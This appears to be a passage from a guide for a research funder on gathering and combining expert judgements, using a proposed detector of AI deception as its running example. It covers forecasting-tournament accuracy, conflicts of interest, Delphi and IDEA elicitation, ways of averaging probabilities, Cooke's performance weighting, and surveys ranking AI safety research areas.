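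On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further out. The institute looked at four results, three of them on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. These are the probabilities each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
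| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, which is a reason to doubt that experts understand technology better in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts also expected almost twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups expected far more than happened. Perhaps experts expect more progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

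Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favors such rules. A foundation that wants to know how capable models will be in 2029 should therefore draw its own trend line before paying any experts, then ask them why it might be wrong.

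The correlations between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy didn't show whose views on the distant future to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore a reason to ask someone about benchmarks, but it gives the foundation little help in choosing between a person who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe and one who thinks it won't.

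### What later panels add

Other contests mostly support the finding about AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

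The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three in total. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecast was still much too low.

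By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports both groups' forecasts of the longest software tasks AI would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. From a baseline of 1.5 hours, experts expected an increase to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. A model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

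The like-minded group in Epoch AI's analysis forecast some benchmark results well. Its median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. It was less accurate on a cybersecurity test, where it expected 62% and models reached 82%. It was even further off on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, where it expected $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

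These contests give the foundation a reason to put both kinds of forecaster on its panel, although none of them involved predicting whether a particular safety project would succeed. Averaging the forecasters' answers usually improves accuracy too.

### When to trust an expert's instinct

Within minutes of opening the application, an expert may feel sure that the detector won't work. Whether that feeling deserves any weight depends on how the expert came by it. Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and a good chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning from experience requires immediate and accurate feedback.

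Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they couldn't at first explain how. The sick infants showed real signs of infection, and the nurses had seen many infants. Stock traders don't meet the conditions, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

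An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for this check. Kahneman and Klein point out that an intuition from real skill feels the same as one from a misleading shortcut, and that people can be very sure of a conclusion based on flimsy evidence if it all points the same way. They also think most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job. For example, an auditor may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud.

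Here is roughly how questions about the detector fare:

| Question | Are there reliable cues? | When does the expert find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the team build the detector in three months? | Yes, from similar engineering projects | Within months |
| Will it catch new kinds of lie in the same model? | Some, if the test lies are good | Within days of a test |
| Will it work on the models of 2029? | Few, because models keep changing | After years |
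| Will a developer adopt it? | Few, because there are few past cases | After a year or more |
| Would it catch a capable model that was hiding its intentions? | Nobody knows | Perhaps never |

The answer about new kinds of lie calls for caution, because quick feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and grew more confident when they fell ill. A researcher who has tested dozens of detectors on role-played lies could similarly have learned the wrong lesson. The foundation should ask what kinds of lies an expert has worked with.

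The two conditions apply to snap judgements. An expert who has never seen a detector used on a truly deceptive model can still reason about how it might fail, and the foundation can check that reasoning. The foundation should give little weight to an expert who offers a verdict without an argument on the bottom three questions in the table.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a proposal usually have something to gain or lose from it. Excluding everyone with an interest might leave the foundation with nobody who understands the detector, so it has to decide which interests matter for which questions.

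Experts shouldn't judge their own conflicts of interest. The European Commission requires people who apply to its expert groups in a personal capacity to disclose anything that could create a conflict. According to a 2012 document from the European Food Safety Authority, the head of the responsible unit there judges whether a declared interest is a conflict. If it may be, the unit head and the chair decide whether the expert can take part. A small foundation would only need an officer who hasn't worked on the application to read a one-page declaration from each candidate.

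Employees of AI companies know better than anyone whether a developer would run the detector, but they may own shares in their employer, and the employer may have a competing tool or dislike outside monitoring. It isn't obvious which way these interests would bias their answers. Someone with shares might exaggerate how fast AI is improving, or play down how often models deceive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. Such panels have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, so the foundation shouldn't dismiss a company's view of AI progress just because the company profits from it.

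A sensible compromise is to ask company staff about facts, such as what a monitor must do before their team would install it, but leave them out of any vote. The foundation should also ask whether a confidentiality agreement limits what they can say, because it could mistake their silence about a known failure for approval.

Researchers applying for the same money have a more obvious conflict of interest, because they gain if the proposal fails. They may also be the best people to find its flaws. The foundation could ask a rival for specific written objections, let the applicants reply, and have someone without a stake judge the exchange. It shouldn't use the rival's score, and it needs the applicants' consent before showing an unpublished method to a competitor. A researcher who won a grant last year and isn't applying now will often know nearly as much.

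The applicants' former supervisors and colleagues are biased in the applicants' favor, and some conflicts of interest don't appear on a disclosure form. Someone who has argued for ten years that model internals are the key to AI safety has a strong interest in being proved right, even with no money at stake. The foundation can't screen that out, but it can also consult someone who has spent as long arguing the opposite.

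### A panel for the detection project

For this proposal, the foundation might choose six people.

1. **A researcher who has built lie detectors and isn't applying for funds.** This person can judge whether the method is new and whether it would catch unfamiliar lies, where experience with real tests is worth most.
2. **Someone who abandoned a similar project.** This person can say why the last attempt failed and whether the applicants have a way around the problem.
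3. **A critic who thinks cheaper methods would do as well.** If asking a model follow-up questions catches the same lies, the foundation doesn't need the detector. Nobody has to invent this person's objections, unlike those of an appointed critic.
4. **A psychologist who has studied lying in people.** Whether a test contains real lies is partly a question about experimental design, and a psychologist has no stake in any school of AI research.
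5. **An engineer who runs monitoring at an AI developer.** The engineer answers factual questions about adoption and alarms, and doesn't vote.
6. **A superforecaster.** Adoption and the state of models in 2029 are questions on which specialists get little feedback, so a record of accurate forecasts is worth more there than knowledge of detectors.

Software might soon be able to take the forecaster's place on a panel of experts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

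At the fees assumed earlier, the six would cost $24,000. If the foundation could afford only three, it should probably keep the detector builder, the person who gave up and the engineer. It can read the critic's papers and draw its own trend lines, but those three know things that nobody has written down.

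## Collecting and combining expert judgements

The foundation's six experts could each answer an email this week, or they could spend a month on a structured study together. The more expensive formats mostly exist to stop experts misreading the question or copying one another. At $2,000 a day, and leaving out the staff's own time, rough costs for the six might be:

| Format | Time per expert | Fees for six |
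|---|---|---|
| Short written query | 30 minutes | $750 |
| Interview | 1.5 hours | $2,250 |
| Scored review form | Half a day | $6,000 |
| Delphi study, three rounds | 6 hours | $9,000 |
| IDEA protocol | 2 days | $24,000 |

### Queries, interviews and review forms

For a short written query, the foundation emails each expert a paragraph about the detector and one or two questions. The expert replies with a probability and a few sentences of explanation. Suppose one expert replied only "70%" and another only "10%". They may disagree about the detector, or one may be counting role-played lies while the other counts only strategic deception. The foundation can't tell which from the numbers alone, so it should ask for reasons with every number, whatever the format of the consultation. Misunderstandings are hard to clear up by email because each clarification takes another exchange and busy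 people stop replying.

For an interview, the expert reads a one-page summary, talks for an hour and later corrects the interviewer's notes. This is the best format for learning things the foundation hadn't thought to ask about, such as why an earlier team gave up. The usual problem is interviewer bias. An officer who likes the project will tend to answer doubts with "But couldn't they fix that?" and let praise pass without comment. It's also hard to compare six conversations that covered different topics. The officer should ask everyone the same few questions, in the same order, before hinting at their own view, and leave open-ended discussion until the end.

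In a scored review, the expert reads the full application and scores it on each of the funder's criteria, say from 1 to 5, with comments. Every reviewer judges the same criteria, which suits a funder with hundreds of applications. But averaging the scores can hide a fatal flaw. A proposed detector that gets 5 for importance, novelty, team and budget but 1 for whether the method can work averages 4.2. It ranks above a project with 4s throughout, even though it probably can't succeed. Setting a minimum score for each criterion prevents this.

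Reviewers also use the scale differently, so if different people read each proposal, the ranking depends partly on who read what. And later events can't show that a 4 for feasibility was wrong. The reviewers in Wu's trial put probabilities on dated milestones, so their answers could at least be checked.

### A Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts can learn from each other without meeting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a large one, run with 272 AI experts between September and November 2025. The experts received definitions of 24 risks and mostly rated only those they knew about. To estimate how severe a risk might be, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and they could add reasons. In the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's answers and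 the anonymised reasons. The organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers, which the expert could change. This saves time but probably also makes people less likely to change their answers.

Having the six experts answer before they see anyone else's view keeps their opinions independent, at least in the first round. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one and the famous one back down without embarrassment.

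Experts' answers often move closer together from round to round. That's useful if they have learned something from each other's reasons, but people also drift towards the middle just because it's the middle. The foundation can ask anyone who changes an answer to say what persuaded them. It should also decide in advance what will count as agreement. For some of their ratings, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to equal the median.

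When experts drop out, the remaining answers can give a false impression of agreement. Suppose four of ten experts give the detector a 10% chance and six give it 50%, for an average of 34%. If three of the sceptics leave, the average rises to 44%, past the 40% the foundation needs, though nobody has changed their mind. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 79% of the experts finished all three rounds. To see whether experts have changed their minds, the foundation should compare the first and last answers of those who stayed.

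Adding more rounds doesn't fix a badly designed question. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale for rating harm covered only effects on people, property, institutions and the environment. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about how to apply the scale, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They had tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, but this caught another problem instead, which was that some existing harms already exceeded the original threshold for catastrophic financial loss of $10 billion a year.

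### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol adds a conversation to the Delphi method. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, wrote their instructions for conservation scientists, but engineers and political forecasters have used the method too. It has four steps:

1. Investigate: after an introductory call, each expert researches the questions and privately returns estimates with reasons. They may consult anyone except each other.
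2. Discuss: the experts see all the estimates on a graph, under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure higher or lower. The group doesn't have to agree.
3. Estimate: each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates.

For a quantity, such as the share of unfamiliar lies the detector will catch, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, then a best guess, and then how sure they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the two limits. Morgan's interviews also put the best guess after the limits. For a single event, such as whether a developer will adopt the detector, Hemming and colleagues do not ask how sure the expert is, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

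Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst converts all the ranges to the same level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 50%, and the expert is 60% sure that the true value is between 40% and 70%. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives 35% to 80%. Experts aren't all asked for a 90% range at the start because people were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves, according to research cited by Hemming and colleagues.

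In one example, participants estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one put it at 0.5 or less, but the outlier's answer was high enough to raise the group average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a case study in natural resource management. Pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved both. Some of the protocol's developers ran the study, and nobody has shown that the protocol works as well for research proposals.

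Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the questioning takes two to six weeks. The guide recommends 10 to 20 experts, though it says more than 6 to 12 adds little, so the foundation's panel is just large enough. If the experts already know each other's work, code names won't do much to hide their identities once they start talking. A weak facilitator may let the most confident person dominate the call, and if the foundation saves money by holding the discussion over email, some arguments will probably end before they are resolved.

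### SaferAI's cybersecurity panel

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI would help criminals attack smaller businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. That 21% rate is close to the Delphi study's, where 20% of tracked invitations led to a completed survey. A foundation that wants six strangers on its panel should expect to invite about thirty. It should ask those who decline for a one-line reason, in case they declined because they think the project is hopeless.

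Each question described a hacking task from a standard test, and the experts were to assume that it was the hardest one an AI model could do. They then estimated something about the attack, such as the chance that criminals with full access to the model would succeed at a particular step. Each expert estimated ten quantities for each of five tasks, gave a range and reasons for all 50 estimates, and reviewed them after the discussion. According to Murray and colleagues, one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI saved some effort by leaving out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. It also tried using language models in place of the experts.

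Cybersecurity experts may have little practice at putting numbers on their beliefs, so SaferAI gave them advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. In a typical calibration exercise, people give 90% ranges for ten quantities and then look up the answers, so they can see how overconfident they are.

Superforecasters then ran the online discussion and questioned the experts about their reasons. A good forecaster doesn't need to know more about malware than the experts do to ask why the answer is 40% and not 20%, or how often similar attacks have succeeded before. Specialists may not think to ask each other these questions.

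Some of the answers were still odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently overlooking that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, though the tasks ranged from easy to very hard. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%.

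Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as you might expect from people who knew they were outliers. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another, whose ranges were hardly wider when their guesses were far from the average. That expert may still have been right and the rest of the group wrong. SaferAI hopes to test its risk models by predicting the results of future experiments.

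### Wording, briefing and payment

Suppose the foundation asks its experts:

> The pilot caught 95% of lies. How likely is it that this promising method will catch at least 80% of lies of a new kind?

Experts can infer from the word "promising" what the foundation hopes to hear, and the 95% gives them a high number to start from. If this wording raises every answer by ten points, experts who would have averaged 35% will average 45%, and the foundation will fund a project it should have declined. Asking more experts won't help, because the wording biases them all in the same direction. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people outside the panel check the draft questions. One of them should probably be someone who dislikes the project.

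Experts can also anchor on figures in background material, even irrelevant ones, so the guide advises holding such material back until after the first round. SaferAI instead gave its experts past attack rates and similar cases from the start. This has some merit, because participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought experts struggle to make informed judgements without data. For the detector, a reasonable compromise is to send the facts about the method and its tests at the start, but hold back the foundation's own 30% estimate and anyone else's forecast. The experts need to see the pilot result, but it should be in the briefing, next to a description of how the applicants got it, rather than in the question.

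The briefing should include the case against the project, since the application is written to persuade funders. Someone other than the applicants could write a page on whether the lies in the pilot study were real lies and whether follow-up questions would catch as many as the proposed method. The applicants should be able to correct factual mistakes in that page, but not tone down its criticism.

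Naming the sponsor can also bias answers. An expert who hopes for a grant from the foundation next year may be reluctant to say that its preferred idea won't work. If the request comes from an AI company, experts' opinions of the company might raise or lower their ratings of the detector. The foundation could have an outside organisation send the questions, check for conflicts of interest and reveal the funder's name only after the first answers are in. The experts should know from the start that their answers will inform a grant, and be free to withdraw once they learn who the funder is.

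Saeri and colleagues disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded their study and reviewed its design, but didn't influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Such disclosure helps readers judge the results, but it doesn't show whether knowing the sponsor would change what an expert says.

The simplest way to pay experts is a flat fee for their time. The fee should be the same whether the verdict is favourable or not, and payable after the last round so that fewer people drop out. The foundation could also pay for accuracy, for example by offering $1,000 × (1 − *e*²), where *e* is the gap between the expert's probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An expert who privately believes 30% can expect $790 for saying 30%, and $750 for saying either 10% or 50%. The honest answer earns the most, but only $40 more than either of these alternatives,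 and the money arrives two years later. A single prize for the most accurate expert would be worse, because it rewards people for giving extreme answers that nobody else has given.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts give the detector chances of 5%, 10% and 40%. There are three common ways to combine probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

- The mean is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.
- The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two if *n* is even.
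- For the geometric mean of odds, turn each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root, *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*). Then turn the result back into a probability, *O* / (1 + *O*).

| Method | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 10 + 40) / 3 | 18.3% |
| Median | The middle of 5, 10 and 40 | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Odds of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.667 give *O* = 0.157, and 0.157 / 1.157 = 0.136 | 13.6% |

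The mean is suitable if the foundation thinks that one of the three experts is right but has no idea which. Each is then equally likely to be right, so the chance of success is 18.3%.

The median is safest when somebody may have misread the question or typed 40 instead of 4. But it ignores how far away the other answers are. A median of 10% would still be 10% if the most optimistic expert had said 95%.

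The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when the experts are all well informed and the differences between small probabilities matter. Changing one answer from 5% to 0.1% barely affects the ordinary mean, even though the first is about fifty times the second. The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. If a test result doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean of the three answers is 23.9% whether the foundation combines them before or after the update, whereas the ordinary mean gives 31% if it combines them before and 28% if it combines them after. But one overconfident expert can badly distort the geometric mean. If the 5% becomes 0.1%, the result falls from 13.6% to 4%, and if anyone says 0%, it falls to zero.

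The method used to combine the estimates can determine whether the foundation funds the project. If the project cost $750,000 and success were worth $5 million, it would need a 15% chance of success to break even. The foundation would fund it using the mean, but not using either of the other methods.

However it combines the answers, the foundation should also report them individually. Answers of 5%, 10% and 40% have the same mean as three answers of 18.3%. If the experts all said 18.3%, there would be little to gain from asking them more questions, but when they disagree this much, it matters a great deal who is right. If the foundation could find out, it would fund the project only when the optimist who said 40% was right, which on average would be worth about $250,000 more than funding it based on the mean. It should at least ask the optimist what the others have missed.

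When a project depends on several steps, the combined estimate also depends on when the foundation averages the experts' figures. Suppose the detector has to work and a developer has to adopt it. One expert gives both steps a 90% chance and another gives both 10%. Averaging each step first gives 50% × 50% = 25%. Multiplying each expert's figures first gives 81% and 1%, which average to 41%. The second method is usually better because it keeps each expert's estimates together. SaferAI used a similar method in a simulation that repeatedly picked an expert at random, with equal chances, and drew every figure in that run from that expert's ranges.

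Quantities such as costs or numbers of attackers are harder to average because one guess can be thousands of times too high. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that experts' single best guesses vary widely and that very large errors are common enough to cause problems. In simulations with such errors, the average may not stabilize, however many guesses it includes, which is another reason to ask experts for ranges.

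The analyst can then average the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately, as Hemming and colleagues do. This takes minutes in a spreadsheet. The analyst can instead fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and average the distributions. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that two large studies found this second method more accurate.

### Weighting experts by test scores

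So far every expert has counted equally. The classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, gives more weight to those who do well on a test. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' field, with answers that the analyst knows and the experts don't. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past price changes before they forecast future ones. The foundation might use results from its grantees' unpublished reports.
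2. For each question, the expert usually gives three figures. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
3. The analyst scores calibration. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle bands, and one above the highest. The analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell in each band and *p* is the share that should have. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom turns this into a score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance.
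4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher the more narrowly the expert's figures concentrate the probability. Without this score, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be of use.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff gets zero. The analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to one.
6. For the real question, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

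Calibration affects an expert's weight far more than informativeness does. Suppose the true answers to 20 questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across a cautious expert's four bands, which gives a calibration score of 0.62. For an overconfident expert they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so only half are inside the 90% ranges. This much overconfidence is common, but it gives a score of 0.00014. If the cautious expert typically gives figures like 20%, 40% and 60%, and the other gives 35%, 40% and 45%, their informativeness scores are about 0.56 and 1.76. The overconfident expert is about three times as informative, but the cautious one still gets 99.9% of the weight.

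This severity may be justified. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the model from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. It points out that the researchers scored the results with the same formula and test questions they had used to set the weights. This gave Cooke's weights an unfair advantage. A fairer method is to set the weights on some of the test questions and score the combined answers on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes tests of this kind on 62 studies and concludes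 that weighting still helps.

It is less clear how much performance weighting adds. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts and 580 test questions. Their baseline was the average of the experts' median estimates. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved on this baseline by 46%. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which doesn't require testing the experts. Cooke also co-authored much of the evidence for Cooke's model.

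Another objection is that the tests are too short. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) summarises Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions can't show whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Test questions may also be related. If five of them depend on how one language model behaves, an expert who misjudges that model gets all five wrong, and the usual score treats this as five separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

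Weights help most when some members of the panel are much worse than others, as *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) also found with panels of language models. The foundation has already screened its six experts, and it would struggle to write even ten good test questions about detectors. A good score on questions about last year's test results also wouldn't be strong evidence that an expert can predict what AI companies will adopt in 2029. For one grant, the foundation should weight the experts equally and put the effort into getting ranges and reasons from them. A foundation that consults the same people every year could keep their forecasts and test the experts on those once enough of the outcomes are known.

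## What surveys of AI safety experts say about interventions

Before the foundation recruits its own six experts, it can read what several hundred have already told other organisations in surveys. Reading these surveys takes an afternoon, whereas running a new one takes most of a year. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, began consulting experts about the design of one survey in late October 2024 and published the results in May 2025.

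Six surveys since 2023 are useful here, but their questions differ. In some, experts judged whether a practice is a good idea or whether a research field deserves money. Only two had experts estimate how likely a disaster is with and without safeguards, which is closest to what the foundation needs for its expected-value calculation.

### Agreeing that a measure is a good idea

In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported "overwhelming support" for practices such as assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it. According to the full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, they invited 92 experts from academia, civil society and "AGI labs", the companies trying to build AI that matches people at most mental work. The 51 who replied said how much they agreed with 50 statements about what these labs should do.

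Respondents can agree that a company should assess risks without giving anything up. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to review the paper. Both rated it highly, but one, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, wondered whether respondents would still support audits that significantly delayed a product. Over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs, and some of the statements described what labs already did or planned to do, so lab staff were partly endorsing their employers' policies. The paper also concluded that labs need to improve their risk management. An evaluator couldn't see how that followed, and it doesn't, because agreement that labs should do something isn't evidence that they fail to do it.

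In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would be.

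Those percentages measure how many experts support an intervention, not how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose 90% of experts think audits would cut a risk by 1%, while 40% think a strict rule for halting development would cut it by 50%, and in each case the rest expect no effect. Audits would get much more support in a survey. But if every expert is equally likely to be right, the expected reduction is 0.9% from audits and 20% from the halting rule.

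Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. A foundation paying for a campaign to make audits compulsory can't assume any of this. It would have to multiply whatever effect audits have by the chance that a law passes and is properly enforced.

The feasibility figures are even less help in choosing between measures. At least 91% of experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, but this may mostly reflect how few bothered to mark a measure as not yet feasible. A question that made experts choose a combination of up to ten measures was more useful, because they had to leave out most of the list. Incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release each appeared in more than 40% of these combinations.

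The 2024 results are only partly independent confirmation of the 2023 ones. Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the earlier paper and counted previous expert recommendation among their criteria for including a measure, and one researcher worked on both surveys. But the samples differed, and the 2024 respondents agreed with most of the measures even though only 7.9% of them came from industry. Loyalty to employers therefore can't explain all of the agreement, though a shared concern about safety might.

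### Importance times tractability

A funder choosing between research fields needs something that separates them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to provide it with a list of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. Experts picked the broad categories they knew and said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

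- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The "promise" score, out of 25, is the average importance multiplied by the average tractability. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities came second, tests for deception and similar behaviour third, and monitoring of AI agents fourth.

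Multiplying agreement scores for importance and tractability can rank problems in the wrong order. Multiplication works when importance is measured in dollars and tractability as the percentage of the problem a grant would solve. If solving one problem is worth $10 billion and a grant would get 1% of the way there, the grant is worth $100 million. If solving another is worth $1 billion and the same grant would get 3% of the way, the grant is worth $30 million. An expert might give the first problem 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, and the second 4 for both. The second would then win by 16 to 15, though the grant would do less than a third as much good there. The scale stops at 5, so experts can't use it to say that one problem is ten times as important as another.

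The small number of ratings is a bigger practical problem. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person but only 5.2 per area. The top area's perfect importance score comes from three people. If one of them had answered "neutral", the area's promise score would have dropped to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth instead of first. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 0.8 points, an area with four raters has a standard error of about 2.5 on its promise score. The gap between first place and fifteenth is only 4.25. By contrast, adding the two ratings instead of multiplying them would leave the same five areas at the top.

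The ranking covers 76 areas and leaves out 29 that received two or fewer ratings on at least one question. The excluded areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Their absence reflects who answered the survey, so a funder shouldn't read it as a low rating of the work.

A funder should also read the full table before the recommendations. The executive summary recommends spending on "scalable oversight tools", citing high promise and strong consensus, but the five areas in the survey's scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd and 69th. The phrase may have been meant to cover agent monitoring, which ranked fourth, but a funder could easily take it to mean the scalable oversight category and fund the wrong work.

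O'Brien and colleagues also describe eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. In these areas, importance exceeds tractability by at least one point:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings of each | Promise rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 and 4 | 44 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7 and 6 | 41 |
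| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3 and 4 | 12 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 and 4 | 58 |
| Securing model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 and 4 | 31 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 and 7 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 and 4 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 and 8 | 39 |

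(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Confidential computing keeps data and weights in protected hardware while a computer uses them. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it actually knows.)

"Not tractable" is too strong, because only two of the eight areas fall below 3, the neutral point on this scale. Understanding how models reason is even among the 15 most promising areas.

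O'Brien and colleagues infer that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. That's plausible for supply chains, but nobody asked the experts what $100 million would achieve. A low score at $10 million could mean that the work needs more money, or that something other than money is holding it back. A large funder considering these areas should ask a few specialists which explanation is right before committing more money.

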